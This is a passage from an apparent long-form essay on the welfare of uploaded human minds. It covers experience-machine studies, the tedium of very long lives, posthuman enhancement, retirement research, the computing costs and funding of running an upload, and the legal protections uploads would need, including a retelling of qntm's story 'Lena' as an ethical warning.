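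For decades, most philosophers thought this refuted hedonism. If people turn down the happier life, the best explanation seems to be that contact with reality is good for them in itself. But they might refuse for other reasons. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers put the earlier version to 79 first-year students, and 66 refused. About a third of those who refused gave reasons that ignored the terms of the offer, such as a fear that the machine would break down. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Guido Löhr later found that philosophers made such mistakes about as often as other people.

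De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked students whether they would leave an experience machine rather than whether they would enter one. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door, apologises for a mix-up, tells you that you have spent your whole life in an experience machine, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. There were three groups of 24 students. De Brigard told the first group that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, the second that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and the third nothing about their real lives.

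This stops reality from being the familiar option, but makes the machine familiar instead. Weijers therefore invented a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and has had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Boris must choose between the two for good, and he will not remember choosing. The students had to say which was better for Boris himself. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, put a similar question to 81 people online, but made Boris equally happy in either life.

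In *Experience Machine Experiments*, a set of workshop slides that was not peer-reviewed, Weijers (2018) tested whether people were attached to reality or to their families. He offered 140 Americans a permanent place in a machine that held nobody else. He made the same offer to another 101, but told them that all their friends and relatives had already entered their own machines and would be out of reach either way.

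| Experiment | Choice | Share favouring the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers, Nozick's version | Leave ordinary life for the machine | 16% |
| De Brigard, prison | Stay in the machine or wake up in jail | 87% |
| De Brigard, Monaco | Stay in the machine or wake up rich | 50% |
| De Brigard, no details | Stay in the machine or wake up to an unknown life | 46% |
| Weijers, Boris | A happier life in the machine or a real one | 55% |
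| Rowland, Boris | Equally happy lives, in the machine or real | 10% |
| Weijers, solitary machine | Leave ordinary life, family still outside | 42% |
| Weijers, solitary machine | Leave ordinary life, family already gone | 68% |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the 13 per cent who chose reality in the prison version as evidence of status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are, but does not mention the prison. Most people would want to avoid prison regardless of how much they value reality. The Monaco version is better evidence, because half its students stayed in the machine even though reality also offered them a very pleasant life. De Brigard (2025) again suggests in *Reality Doesn't Matter* that status quo bias and dislike of risk may explain people's choices about the machine. The bias itself seems to be real. *Revisiting status quo bias* reports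 a replication of four decision problems from the original 1988 research, with over 600 Americans, that found strong support for the bias in three of them.

Status quo bias explains some of the refusal, but plenty of reluctance remains. Weijers's students were 40 percentage points more willing to choose the machine in his version of the scenario than in Nozick's. Cleaning up the wording accounted for 16 of those points and asking about a stranger for 12. Dividing Boris's past equally between machine and reality, the only change aimed solely at the status quo, accounted for the last 12, and it made the same difference in an earlier round with other students.

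Rowland's result shows that nearly everyone prefers reality when they give up no happiness for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 who chose reality wrote that it made no difference. A better objection is that anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose reality when they lose no happiness by it, so the answers tell us little about how much happiness people would give up for it. Rowland explains the earlier results by saying that many people value both reality and pleasure, but value pleasure more, which fits the difference between the prison and Monaco cases.

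Family made a difference of 26 points in Weijers's slides, more than twice as much as dividing Boris's past. People therefore seem to be attached to reality partly because of the people in it. This may also help explain why De Brigard's students stayed in the machine, since leaving would have meant losing everyone they knew.

Experiments on pure pleasure are harder to compare. When Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill that made people feel wonderful but still let them perceive the world, acceptance rose from 29 to 53 per cent. But when Kimberly Inglis asked students at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being was plugged into a machine that gave a constant high like heroin's, only 5.3 per cent called it a good future to aim for. This counts against Faggella's bliss as an ideal, but her question was about everybody's future, and some of the students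 may have been judging what was morally right rather than what would be good for them.

If status quo bias affects uploads as it does students, Joan would probably choose to stay where she is even if her hosts told her the truth and offered to let her out. Someone who still has a biological body might refuse to join her for the same reason. So the hosts could not defend the arrangement just by pointing out that nobody leaves. The experiments also give little reason to object to virtual surroundings as such. Unlike someone in Nozick's machine, an upload can know that her house is virtual, have conscious neighbours and follow the news from outside.

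### Whether a very long life would become tedious

Even a shared world might become dull after a few centuries. Bernard Williams argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that an endless life would have to. His title comes from a play by Karel Čapek, later an opera, about a woman named Elina Makropulos who takes an elixir of life and stays 42 years old for 300 years. By the end she is bored, cold and indifferent to everything. She refuses another dose and dies. Williams thought her boredom was no accident, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

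1. Some desires assume that you will be alive. Wanting dinner tomorrow gives you no reason to live until tomorrow. Other desires do give you a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to finish a book or bring up a child. Williams called these categorical desires.
2. An endless life is worth wanting only if the person living it is you and the life fits the categorical desires you have now.
3. If your character stays much the same, everything that could happen to a person like you, and mean something to you, will eventually have happened. You will then be bored, as Elina was.
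4. If your character keeps changing, new desires will eventually replace all your present ones. The life will no longer give you what you now want from it, and it may not be yours.

John Martin Fischer replied in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that step 3 leaves out a difference between pleasures. Some are the kind you don't want to repeat. A man who is afraid of heights might climb a mountain to prove that he can, and have no wish to do it again. But food, sex, music and prayer can stay enjoyable as long as you leave enough time between one occasion and the next. On step 4, Fischer pointed out that people's characters change in ordinary lives too. A woman of 20 can look forward to being 60 without expecting to have the same interests, provided that she changes in the right way, for instance by learning from experience.

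Fischer's reply shows that tedium isn't inevitable. Someone who heard the *St Matthew Passion* every Easter for a thousand years would hear it a thousand times. An organist who plays a hymn every Sunday for 20 years plays it about as often, and some organists still like the hymn. Nobody knows whether people could still enjoy the same music after a million years, but a retiree who could end her life when she had had enough would not need to know in advance. Williams was arguing against a life with no end, and his argument is much weaker against a long life that the person living it can end.

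An upload might also be able to edit her own boredom. Williams would have objected, because he thought of boredom as rather like perception. It is how we notice that our surroundings have little to offer, so without it we could miss that. That seems right in some cases, but a depressed person may find everything tedious when nothing is wrong with her surroundings, and a listener may stop enjoying a favourite piece of music simply because her nervous system has got used to it. Restoring the listener's pleasure would be more like getting her sense of taste back after a cold.

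Hedonists should welcome either kind of editing, as long as it works. A desire theorist would ask whether the retiree wanted the change herself and would still want it after thinking it over. An objective-list theorist would point out that enjoying the same crossword every morning for 10,000 years adds plenty of pleasure but no new knowledge or achievement.

Deleting the memory of the crossword could also make it new every morning. The man on Schwitzgebel's dance floor never gets tired of it partly because he can't remember more than an hour of it. Hedonists can count each fresh enjoyment at full value. But forgetting cuts the psychological connections that, on some views, make the later person you, so enough of it would bring back the problem in step 4. Someone who forgot everything each night also probably couldn't finish anything that took longer than a day.

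A retiree can avoid both repetition and forgetting only if her mind keeps growing. If her memory could hold 1,000 years of experience in full detail, after 10,000 years she could keep at most a tenth of her life in that detail. Bostrom (2008) likewise says in a footnote to *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* that an extremely long life will become static or repetitive unless mental growth continues. Most of his paper is about whether such growth would be good for the person who grows.

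### Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman

Bostrom calls someone posthuman if she has at least one central capacity far beyond what anyone now alive could reach without new technology. The capacities he discusses are health, thought and emotion. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good and that most people now living could benefit from becoming posthuman. He does not say that every posthuman life would be good, and he leaves out the risks, the costs and the effects on society.

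Bostrom mainly argues that people already want more of these capacities, and that those who know most about having them are often the keenest. In one survey, only 27 per cent of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but 64 per cent said it would be worth giving up alcohol and stress and watching their diet to live that long. He suspects that people took the first question as a chance to show that they had come to terms with death. Of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41 per cent would not trade any of their remaining time for better health, and another 28 per cent would give up at most one month in twelve. Bostrom also thinks that gifted musicians are at least as eager to improve as people with no ear for music. If improvements are worth having up to the best humans can do now, it would be strange if they stopped being worth having at exactly that point.

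Bostrom also imagines a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and the sea, where one could reasonably expect to find something valuable. The range of possible posthuman lives is likewise far wider than the range of human ones. Bostrom accepts that it must also include a great many horrible lives, so the story is a good argument for exploring posthuman lives but not for committing to one before learning more about them.

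A life can be good even if switching to it would not be good for you. In Bostrom's example, an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs might admit that Joseph Haydn had the better life, but to become Haydn he would have to lose all his memories and his whole personality. Becoming posthuman need not involve such a loss. Bostrom thinks you would most clearly remain yourself if you chose each step freely, changed gradually, and gained new abilities without losing old ones. It would also help to keep your memories, many of your desires and friendships, and a sense that the changes belonged in your life story. He compares this to growing up. Adults remember almost nothing of infancy, but we don't think it bad for a child to become an adult.

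The comparison with children is a fairly good answer to step 4 of Williams's argument, but children grow up among adults who have arranged the world partly for their benefit. Bostrom similarly assumes that his posthumans live in a posthuman society that suits them and offers them as many opportunities as ours offers us. Retirees might not live in a society like that. They could become much cleverer than any human has ever been and still find that the successors did all the important work.

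### What there would be to do

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers what would make life good in a "solved world", where people no longer have to do anything out of practical necessity. He discussed the question with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg in Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024). He compares practical necessity to the hard shell that gives an insect its shape, because chores such as earning the rent and brushing our teeth give our lives structure. A solved world would remove that structure, but Bostrom does not think this would ruin life, and in the interview he lists the good things that would remain.

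He starts with pleasure, which he thinks intellectuals are too quick to dismiss and which might be the most important item. He then adds what he calls experience texture, meaning that the pleasure comes from something worth attending to, such as beauty or an important truth. This is still a life of contemplation, so he adds artificial purpose. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but the point is to get it there with a club. People in a solved world could likewise set themselves goals that rule out asking a machine for help. Chess is an encouraging precedent, since people still play it long after computers became unbeatable.

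Some people will find made-up goals unsatisfying, and for them Bostrom suggests purposes that come from other people. If a friend you care about wants you in particular to do something, no machine can do it for you. He admits that the bare example is a bit hokey, but traditions often work this way. A robot can't keep up your family's customs for you, and Greenberg points out that a couple might be disappointed by a wedding speech that their friend had left to an AI. Bostrom also mentions "quiet values", such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape. He thinks we overlook these now because urgent needs outshine them, as the sun outshines the stars.

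The list works better for some theories of welfare than for others. Joan already has the first two items, and her hosts could easily give her the third. But they would have to bring in somebody else to give her a friend who really wanted her to do something. Desire theorists and objective-list theorists therefore have a reason to prefer a shared retirement, while a hedonist has one only if Joan would enjoy it more. An objective-list theorist may also doubt that winning a game is much of an achievement, though people today admire chess champions, who produce nothing useful.

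### What ordinary retirement can tell us

Pensioners provide evidence about how people fare when they stop working and live on. But many people retire because they are ill, which makes retirement look worse than it is. Aspen Gorry, Devon Gorry and Sita Slavov tried to avoid this bias in *Does Retirement Improve Health and Life Satisfaction?* (2018) by using the ages at which Americans qualify for pensions. Turning 62 makes people more likely to retire but doesn't suddenly make them ill. They found that retirement improved life satisfaction within about four years, and that many of the improvements in health came later.

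Esteban Calvo, Kelly Haverstick and Steven Sass found in *Gradual Retirement, Sense of Control, and Retirees' Happiness* (2009) that retirees' happiness depended more on whether they saw retirement as chosen or forced than on whether it was gradual or sudden. This matters for any plan to retire all of humanity, because many people like their jobs and might feel forced out. But forced retirees have often lost their health or their employer as well, so we can't attribute all their unhappiness to the lack of choice.

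Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in *Changing Identity* (2014) that unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, even though they had already been out of work. This is probably because nobody expects a pensioner to have a job. If so, being useless might bother people much less when everybody else was useless too.

Old age itself seems to do less harm than one might expect. Bostrom cites a survey of 60,000 adults in 40 countries, which found that life satisfaction rose slightly between people's twenties and their eighties. Pleasant feelings became less frequent, but another study he cites suggests that the cause was poor health, which an upload could avoid.

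All this evidence comes from retirements that last perhaps 20 years. Pensioners live among people who still work, and many have grandchildren to mind or a vote that counts. An upload might retire for a thousand years with nobody depending on her. The studies give some reason to think people can live well without paid work, but very little to think they can do so when nobody needs them.

### Company

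The most obvious companions for an upload are other uploads. They would face the same problems and could meet her in the same virtual places, as long as they ran at about the same speed. Friends still in their bodies would be harder to stay in touch with. If she ran a thousand times faster than an ordinary brain, a ten-minute phone call would take her about a week, and a friend who stopped to think for five seconds would leave her waiting for well over an hour. She could slow down for the call, but that would leave her less time for herself in each calendar year. The two of them would also grow apart quickly, because she could live through more than 80 years in the month between two visits.

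Simulated companions would be easier, because their makers could set them to her speed and give them any temperament she liked. In *Do No Harm Policy for Minds in Other Substrates*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2019) consider a world where each transferred human mind has its own simulated universe. They doubt that many people could stay happy there without others to talk to, so each universe would need simulated characters, some of whom might be sentient. Even the lesser programs running the universe might be able to suffer, though Ziesche and Yampolskiy call all this speculative.

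The characters might suffer because their owner was cruel, or because she hurt them without realising it. They might also suffer in her absence, since they could hurt one another, and a companion that ran faster than its owner could be left in tedium for years between her visits. The proposed remedy is a sensor that makes the owner feel, or otherwise perceive, measurable signs of suffering in any character she is dealing with. If the signs passed a threshold, she would have to stop, and the system could step in if she didn't. The proposal would also forbid her to delete sentient characters against their will, except in self-defence.

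Ziesche and Yampolskiy admit that the sensor would not detect the suffering of lesser programs, and that a sadist could evade it by having one character torment another while he watched. A more basic difficulty is knowing what to measure, because nobody has a test that shows whether an upload feels anything at all. They reason that if digital minds can feel pain, there must be quantitative signs of it, and that everything in a computer can be inspected, but someone would still have to know which numbers indicated pain.

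If Joan's husband were sentient and miserable, that would be terrible for him. On a hedonist view, it would make Joan's life worse only if she knew or it affected her mood in some other way. On a desire theory, it would be bad for her too if she wanted him to be happy, as most spouses do. An objective-list theorist might say that a marriage has much less value if one partner secretly suffers.

Making the companions insentient would solve the moral problem but bring back the loneliness. Greenberg told Bostrom that talking to AIs would lose much of its meaning for him if they were not conscious. Bostrom replied that people might stop thinking about the question after a while. He added that some artificial companions might be conscious and might be better friends than most humans. A conscious companion who could leave but stayed because he liked the retiree would satisfy all three theories.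 But he would also need a decent life of his own, so any plan for her retirement would have to provide for him too.

### What each theory requires

Hedonism requires:

- experiences that feel good for most of her subjective time;
- as little pain as possible;
- a long life, provided that it stays pleasant;
- protection from boredom, by variety or by editing.

Desire theory requires:

- that the things she most wants are real, which for most people would include the love of friends and family;
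- enough truth about her situation to know whether she is getting what she wants;
- desires that nobody has rewritten to match whatever is on offer;
- enough time to finish what she cares about.

Objective-list theory requires:

- knowledge, including some idea of where she is and who runs the place;
- achievements, which may have to come from games, art or study;
- friends who are conscious;
- some pleasure in all this, and enough time for it.

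For nearly everyone, all three theories would require:

- freedom from severe or lasting pain, which hedonists count directly, most people strongly want, and objective-list theorists usually count as bad in itself;
- a working capacity for enjoyment;
- enough subjective time, for as long as the life stays good;
- some way to change the life, or to end it, if it goes badly.

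## What it costs to keep an uploaded person running, and for how long

An upload needs enough subjective time under all three theories, and somebody has to pay for it. Her machine needs electricity, cooling and eventually replacement. How much of these she uses depends mostly on how fast she runs.

### Why a faster life costs more

*Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace 2015) compares two uploads, Anna and Ben. Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, so she needs about twice as much computing power, which costs about twice as much. But they need about the same amount of memory, because each has one brain's contents to store.

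Halving an upload's speed nearly halves the cost of running it, as long as computing is most of that cost. Two half-speed uploads could take turns on the same processors, for example. Below a certain speed, memory becomes the main expense and slowing down further saves very little. Hanson used Grace's figures to estimate that speed at about one ten-billionth of human speed, with a plausible range from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth. At one ten-billionth of human speed, an upload would experience about a year in the time since the universe began.

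An upload can also run faster than a human. Hanson explained on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show that a brain does many things in parallel, so its emulation can be spread over more processors. He thinks that, up to about a million times human speed, the hourly cost of running an upload rises roughly in proportion to its speed. If so, a subjective year costs about the same at any speed in this range. To live that year in a day, an upload needs 365 times as much hardware, but only for a 365th of the time.

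Running an upload more slowly may save less than this suggests. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulations of mammal-sized brains are now limited mainly by memory and the connections between processors, not by processing power. If that remains true, memory might make up most of an upload's running cost even at speeds far above one ten-billionth.

### How Hanson's ems work and retire

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes an economy in which uploads do most of the work. Employers can copy good workers, and they keep doing so until wages fall almost to the cost of running the copies. Hanson expects this once about 1,000 people have been scanned to compete for jobs and about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds are available. Nearly all wages would then be within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Energy and cooling would cost about as much as renting the hardware.

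Hanson expects this economy to double every few weeks, compared with about every 15 years today. He bases the estimate on how long present factories take to produce their own mass in goods, and on how growth sped up in earlier economic eras. The typical em would run at 1,000 times human speed, so it would experience about 83 years during a one-month doubling. Hanson chose this speed partly because that is roughly the length of a career. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he says he expects an em's mind to become too inflexible to compete with younger ones after a subjective century or so, and the em then has to retire to a slower speed.

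An uploaded person who slows from 1,000 times human speed to ordinary human speed cuts her cost of living by 99.9 per cent. She could pay the remaining cost from investments, according to *Reason*'s review "Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World". She could also have herself archived and revived now and then to see what had happened.

Her speed affects who she can easily meet as well as her bills. Ems at 1,000 times human speed have to be within 15 kilometres of one another to meet comfortably in virtual reality, because signals take time to travel. At a million times human speed, they have to be within 15 metres. Hanson adds on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that ems who often talk to one another would tend to settle on similar speeds. Slow retirees would be left out of many of these conversations. In his post *The Ghosts Of Em*, he compares these retirees to ghosts, who are slow to answer,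 have little influence and are usually best ignored.

A slower upload also experiences less life before the em era ends, and Hanson thinks the whole era might last only a year or two. In two calendar years, an upload running at a thousandth of human speed experiences about 17 hours. At a millionth she experiences about a minute, and at a ten-billionth six milliseconds. Nearly anybody could afford to run at that last speed forever, but as Grace points out, an upload that slow would in effect jump straight to whatever came next.

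Hanson's forecast assumes that uploads arrive well before software can match people at most jobs. He had asked AI researchers how far their own subfields had moved towards human ability in 20 years. The median answer was 5 to 10 per cent, which suggested that matching it would take another two to four centuries. That estimate now looks far too long. Jim Rutt, the podcast's host, argued that there would be little point in uploads if software could do the work first. He may well be right about uploads as workers, but a retiree's computing costs would still rise with the speed at which she runs. Most people's uploads would struggle to find work even in Hanson's world, because he expects most uploads to be copies of the few hundred most productive humans.

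### How much computing one person needs

Nobody can yet say what it would cost to run an uploaded person for a subjective year, because nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. Estimates usually count floating-point operations, which are single calculations, such as additions or multiplications, on decimal numbers. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) takes 10¹⁶ operations per second as a reference figure for a human brain, within a published range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. It uses this figure as a convenient unit and does not claim that this much computing would reproduce a mind.

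The figures for emulation are higher. AI Impacts (2015), the research group Grace wrote for, lists Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for the three levels of detail that participants in their workshop found most plausible. The estimates are 10¹⁸ operations per second for a network of simple spiking neurons, 10²² for a model that divides each neuron into thousands of electrical compartments, and 10²⁵ for one that also tracks the chemistry inside them.

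To convert these figures into dollars, suppose that a processor doing 10¹⁵ operations per second rents for $2 an hour, and that the price of computing halves every two years. Both assumptions are round numbers, and the calculations leave out the problem of connecting the processors.

| What the computer has to do | Operations per second at human speed | Cost of a subjective year | Time until it costs $10,000 |
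|---|---|---|---|
| Match the reference figure for a brain | 10¹⁶ | $175,000 | 8 years |
| Emulate simple spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | $17.5 million | 22 years |
| Emulate electrical compartments | 10²² | $175 billion | 48 years |
| Emulate the chemistry too | 10²⁵ | $175 trillion | 68 years |

Running an uploaded person for a year at the highest level of detail would cost more than the world now earns in a year. At the other extreme, Reason mentions a suggestion by Marvin Minsky, the artificial intelligence pioneer, that 10 billion minds might one day fit on a computer costing a few hundred dollars to run, or a few millionths of a cent each. The $10,000 used below is therefore only a convenient figure within this range.

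### Spending the money at once or living on the interest

Suppose a retiree has a fund F, which earns a return r after inflation, and each subjective year costs her c. She also faces a hazard h, the chance in each calendar year that she is destroyed, seized or switched off for good. The following model is illustrative and does not come from Hanson or the other writers. It assumes that nobody confiscates the fund.

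1. If she spends everything at once, she can rent a great deal of hardware and live F/c subjective years within a few days. The hazard hardly matters, because so little calendar time passes.
2. If she lives on the interest, she has rF to spend each year. That pays for a running speed of s = rF/c for as long as she survives.
3. With a constant hazard, she survives for 1/h calendar years on average. Her expected subjective life is therefore s/h, or rF/(ch).
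4. This is r/h times as long as the life she could have had at once. Living on the interest gives her more expected life only if r is greater than h.

The size of the fund and the price of computing both cancel out, so on this measure rich and poor retirees should make the same choice.

If running an uploaded person costs $10,000 per subjective year, a fund of $100,000 spent at once buys her 10 subjective years. If the fund is invested at 5 per cent and only the interest is spent, the $5,000 a year pays to run her at half human speed indefinitely, unless something ends the arrangement. With a 1 per cent chance of that each year, she lasts 100 calendar years on average and experiences 50. With a 10 per cent chance, she lasts 10 calendar years on average and experiences 5, which is fewer than if the fund had been spent at once.

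She could also run at human speed until the money ran out, or stay paused while the fund grew. The table gives her expected subjective years under each plan, assuming that interest compounds continuously and storage is free.

| Plan | Calendar time | Hazard 1% | Hazard 5% | Hazard 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend everything at 1,000 times human speed | Under 4 days | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Run at human speed until the money is gone | Up to 14 years | 13 | 10 | 7.5 |
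| Run at half speed on the interest | Until disaster | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Pause for 50 years, then spend everything at 1,000 times human speed | 50 years and 6 weeks | 74 | 10 | 0.8 |

Maximising the expected total leads to an absurd result when the hazard is low. As long as r is greater than h, another year's pause always increases that total, so a retiree who cared about nothing else would never start living. She also has good reason to care about risk. With a hazard of 1 per cent, a 50-year pause carries a 39 per cent chance that she gets nothing. Living on the interest gives her an 82 per cent chance of more than the 10 years she could have had at once, and she can start living straight away.

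The thousand-year upload in the earlier example can be priced with the same arithmetic. Buying all thousand years at once would cost $10 million. With a 5 per cent annual return and a 1 per cent annual hazard, $2 million would pay to run the upload at ten times human speed, and it would still experience a thousand years on average.

### When prices and dangers change

Computing has been getting cheaper for decades, which is a reason to delay spending. If the cost of a subjective year falls by a steady 10 per cent a year, then with interest, the amount of life the fund can buy grows by 15 per cent a year. Living on the interest is then better than spending the money sooner, provided the annual hazard is below 15 per cent.

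Hanson estimates that energy and cooling make up about half the cost. If hardware became free but electricity stayed at the same price, the retiree's costs would halve and then stop falling. At a 1 per cent hazard, she could then run at full human speed on the interest and expect 100 years instead of 50.

Energy might also become more expensive, because she would be bidding against successors with more profitable uses for it. Suppose her costs rise by 3 per cent a year while the fund still earns 5 per cent. If she spends only the interest, she must run a little slower each year, and her expected life at a 1 per cent hazard drops from 50 years to 12.5, barely better than if she spent everything at the start. Owning shares in power stations would give her some protection.

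Her choice of assets would matter even more in Hanson's economy. If that economy doubled every month and her fund grew with it, an untouched $100,000 would become about $410 million in a year. If she spent only the growth, and each subjective year cost $10,000, she could run at 83 times human speed and live 83 to 166 subjective years before the em era ended. If she held the same money in bonds paying 5 per cent, the interest would buy at most one subjective year, and she should spend the capital quickly. Hanson advises people who want to survive in an em world to hold assets that don't depend on wages.

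The retiree is also unlikely to know the hazard. Suppose she thinks 1 per cent and 10 per cent are equally likely. Her expected life on the interest is then the average of 50 years and 5 years, or 27.5 years, so the average hazard of 5.5 per cent, though higher than her return, is not a reason to spend everything at once. She could also spend half the fund on five years immediately and live on the interest from the other half.

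The danger might be concentrated in the posthuman transition. If the hazard were 10 per cent a year for 20 years and 0.1 per cent afterwards, a retiree would have about one chance in seven of surviving those 20 years. If she lived on the interest at half speed, her expected life would still be 72 years, nearly all of it from the years after the transition. If she expected the danger to come later, she should spend the fund before it did. For example, if she knew that her hosts would reclaim the hardware in five years, living on the interest would give her only 2.5 subjective years.

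Running slowly may be dangerous. At a thousandth of human speed, an upload given a day's notice of eviction would have about 86 subjective seconds to read it and reply. An alarm that moved her to faster hardware would help, and Hanson expects uploads to be able to change speed this way. But somebody would have to keep the alarm working and the spare hardware available.

### A trillion years in six hours

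Faggella was speaking loosely when he told Koetsier about a trillion years of bliss in six hours, but the figures are worth checking because six hours makes it sound as if the successors' charity would take few resources.

Faggella's figures imply a speed-up of about 1.5 × 10¹⁵, over a billion times faster than the top speed at which Hanson expects costs to stay proportional. Neurons signal to one another on a scale of milliseconds. At Faggella's speed, light travels about 0.2 nanometres in a subjective millisecond, roughly the width of an atom. If the sugar cube were a centimetre across, a signal would take more than 13 subjective hours to cross it. Faggella specified quantum hardware, but its signals can't travel faster than light either.

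If a signal must instead be able to cross the cube in one subjective millisecond, the speed of light limits the upload to about 30 million times human speed, or 20,000 subjective years in six hours. Allowing 10 milliseconds would raise this to 200,000 years. Real circuits would be slower because they also need time to compute. At a million times human speed, the upload would experience about 680 years in six hours, and a trillion subjective years would take a million calendar years.

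Heat would also be a problem. Even at 10¹⁶ operations per subjective second, a trillion subjective years takes about 3 × 10³⁵ operations. Erasing one bit of information always releases some minimum amount of heat. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the sugar cube would give off at least as much energy in six hours as a 200-kiloton bomb. Hanson's ems use reversible hardware, which avoids most of this heat by not erasing information, but it has to run slowly to save energy.

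Running an uploaded person faster does not reduce the total computing needed for a given number of subjective years. At $10,000 per subjective year, a trillion years for one person would cost $10 quadrillion, or about 90 times the world's current annual output. The same computing could give eight billion people 125 subjective years each.

A more modest offer might be physically possible. To give one person 680 years of experience in six hours, the hosts would need 10²⁴ operations per second if simple spiking neurons were enough, or 10²⁸ if the emulation needed electrical compartments. That would take a billion or ten trillion of the processors assumed earlier. At ordinary human speed, the hosts would need only a millionth as many processors, but would have to keep them running for 680 years. The total computing would be the same, so generous hosts would have little reason to hurry unless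 they expected to want the hardware back. A guest who suspected this should ask for the fast version, just as a retiree facing a high hazard should spend her fund at once.

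## The protections an uploaded person would need

Money can keep an upload running, but it does not stop the operator of her machine from mistreating her. The operator can isolate her, lie to her or kill her, as a captor could with a biological prisoner. The operator can also copy her, pause her, return her to an earlier state, edit her memories and desires, or run her at any speed the hardware allows, and she might not notice most of this.

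### The case of Miguel Acevedo

qntm's short story *Lena* (2021) shows how these powers could combine. It is written as a future encyclopedia article about the first brain scan that could run without crashing. Miguel Acevedo, a neurology graduate, agrees to be scanned in 2031 and is unharmed by the procedure.

The researchers first run the upload at about 8.3 per cent of human speed. He reports extreme discomfort, which turns out to come from an accidental fault in his simulated sense of touch, and they stop when he asks. By then he has been awake for 7 minutes and 15 seconds, or nearly an hour and a half by the laboratory clock. Nothing later in the story suggests that other operators respect such requests.

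Laboratories then make more than 80 copies, each with the permission of the biological Acevedo or of an organisation he founded. That permission is not enough, because the man who gives it is not the one who will wake up in the experiment. The two no longer share a future, whichever of them counts as the original Acevedo, so the upload needs a say of his own.

By 2049 people are sharing the file without permission, and American courts decide that Acevedo has no right to control its use. Copying then becomes unlimited. At the time of the article, at least 6.5 million instances are running at any moment. Together the copies have lived more than 152 billion subjective years, about as much as two billion people living to 76.

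Many copies of Acevedo work. Employers have found by experiment that a new copy cooperates best if they tell him it is the second quarter of 2033. An earlier date makes him suspicious because his surroundings are too realistic, and a later one prompts awkward questions. When he asks to speak to his biological self, they usually say that overwork has kept the biological Acevedo away, for the first time ever. When a job requires them to reveal the true year, they generally tell him that the biological Acevedo is alive and enjoying "a productive retirement". The biological Acevedo died in 2073, having called the upload the greatest mistake of his life. A copy who agrees to work after being told these lies has not consented to the work he is actually doing.

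On simple jobs such as driving or running a warehouse, the uploaded man's work gets worse within 200 to 300 subjective hours, and he rebels within about 100 more. An employer can then start again from the original file, which contains no memory of the work. If every shift lasted 300 hours, 152 billion years would be over four trillion shifts, each worked by a man who thought it was his first. This is worse in one respect than older kinds of forced labour, because slaves could remember what their owners had done, warn newcomers and plan an escape together, while a reset erases both the man's memory of his treatment and his grievance about it.

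Engineers have removed most or all of Acevedo's memories from some versions of the file to save space. Heavier work causes serious mental illness within a year or two. Most other uploads in the story fare worse than he does. They wake in terror, and their operators force them to cooperate using procedures with names like "red-washing".

qntm meant the story mainly as a comment on labour, and it is no forecast. But once the upload exists, the abuses in the story need no further invention, only a server and nobody to object.

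### Why an upload would have a claim to protection

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky propose that two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way, have the same conscious experience, and differ only in what they are made of. They compare rejecting this principle to racism. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza similarly argue that one being deserves less consideration than another only if some relevant difference explains why, and that some possible AIs would not differ from us in any relevant way. An upload is an unusually good candidate for such an AI, because she has a human being's memories, fears and attachments.

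The principle does not cover an upload who feels nothing, so it does not answer Seth or anyone else who thinks consciousness requires life. Given this uncertainty, Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, presumes that an emulation could have whatever mental properties the original had and proposes treating it accordingly. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes him as saying that we should assume emulated people have feelings and deserve rights, even if we have doubts.

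His reason is that mistreating a conscious upload is a much worse mistake than being kind to an unconscious one. That is persuasive for protections that cost little, such as a ban on torment, but weaker for expensive ones. At $10,000 per subjective year, supporting an unconscious upload for a thousand years would waste $10 million that could have helped people who are certainly conscious.

Equal status also doesn't require identical rules. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn against applying current human norms unchanged to minds that differ from ours in important ways. A law that gives every adult one vote works badly if a candidate can make a million copies of himself before the election. No human constitution forbids copying a citizen without her consent, because copying a person has never been possible.

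### What she would need

An uploaded person first needs a right to keep running that does not depend on the operator's goodwill. Holden Karnofsky's *Digital People FAQ*, on Cold Takes, describes a hypothetical world where regulators have prepared for uploads. A private company owns the server, but the people on it have full legal rights. Each starts with some money and a prepaid contract that keeps her running, if she wishes, until at least 100 years after the birth of the person she was copied from. Someone scanned at 70 would be guaranteed 30 years, after which the company could stop running her.

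A contract like this also has to specify her speed. At a thousandth of human speed, she would experience only 11 days in thirty calendar years. Gizmodo reports that Sandberg asked whether an emulation has a right to live in real time so that it can deal properly with people outside.

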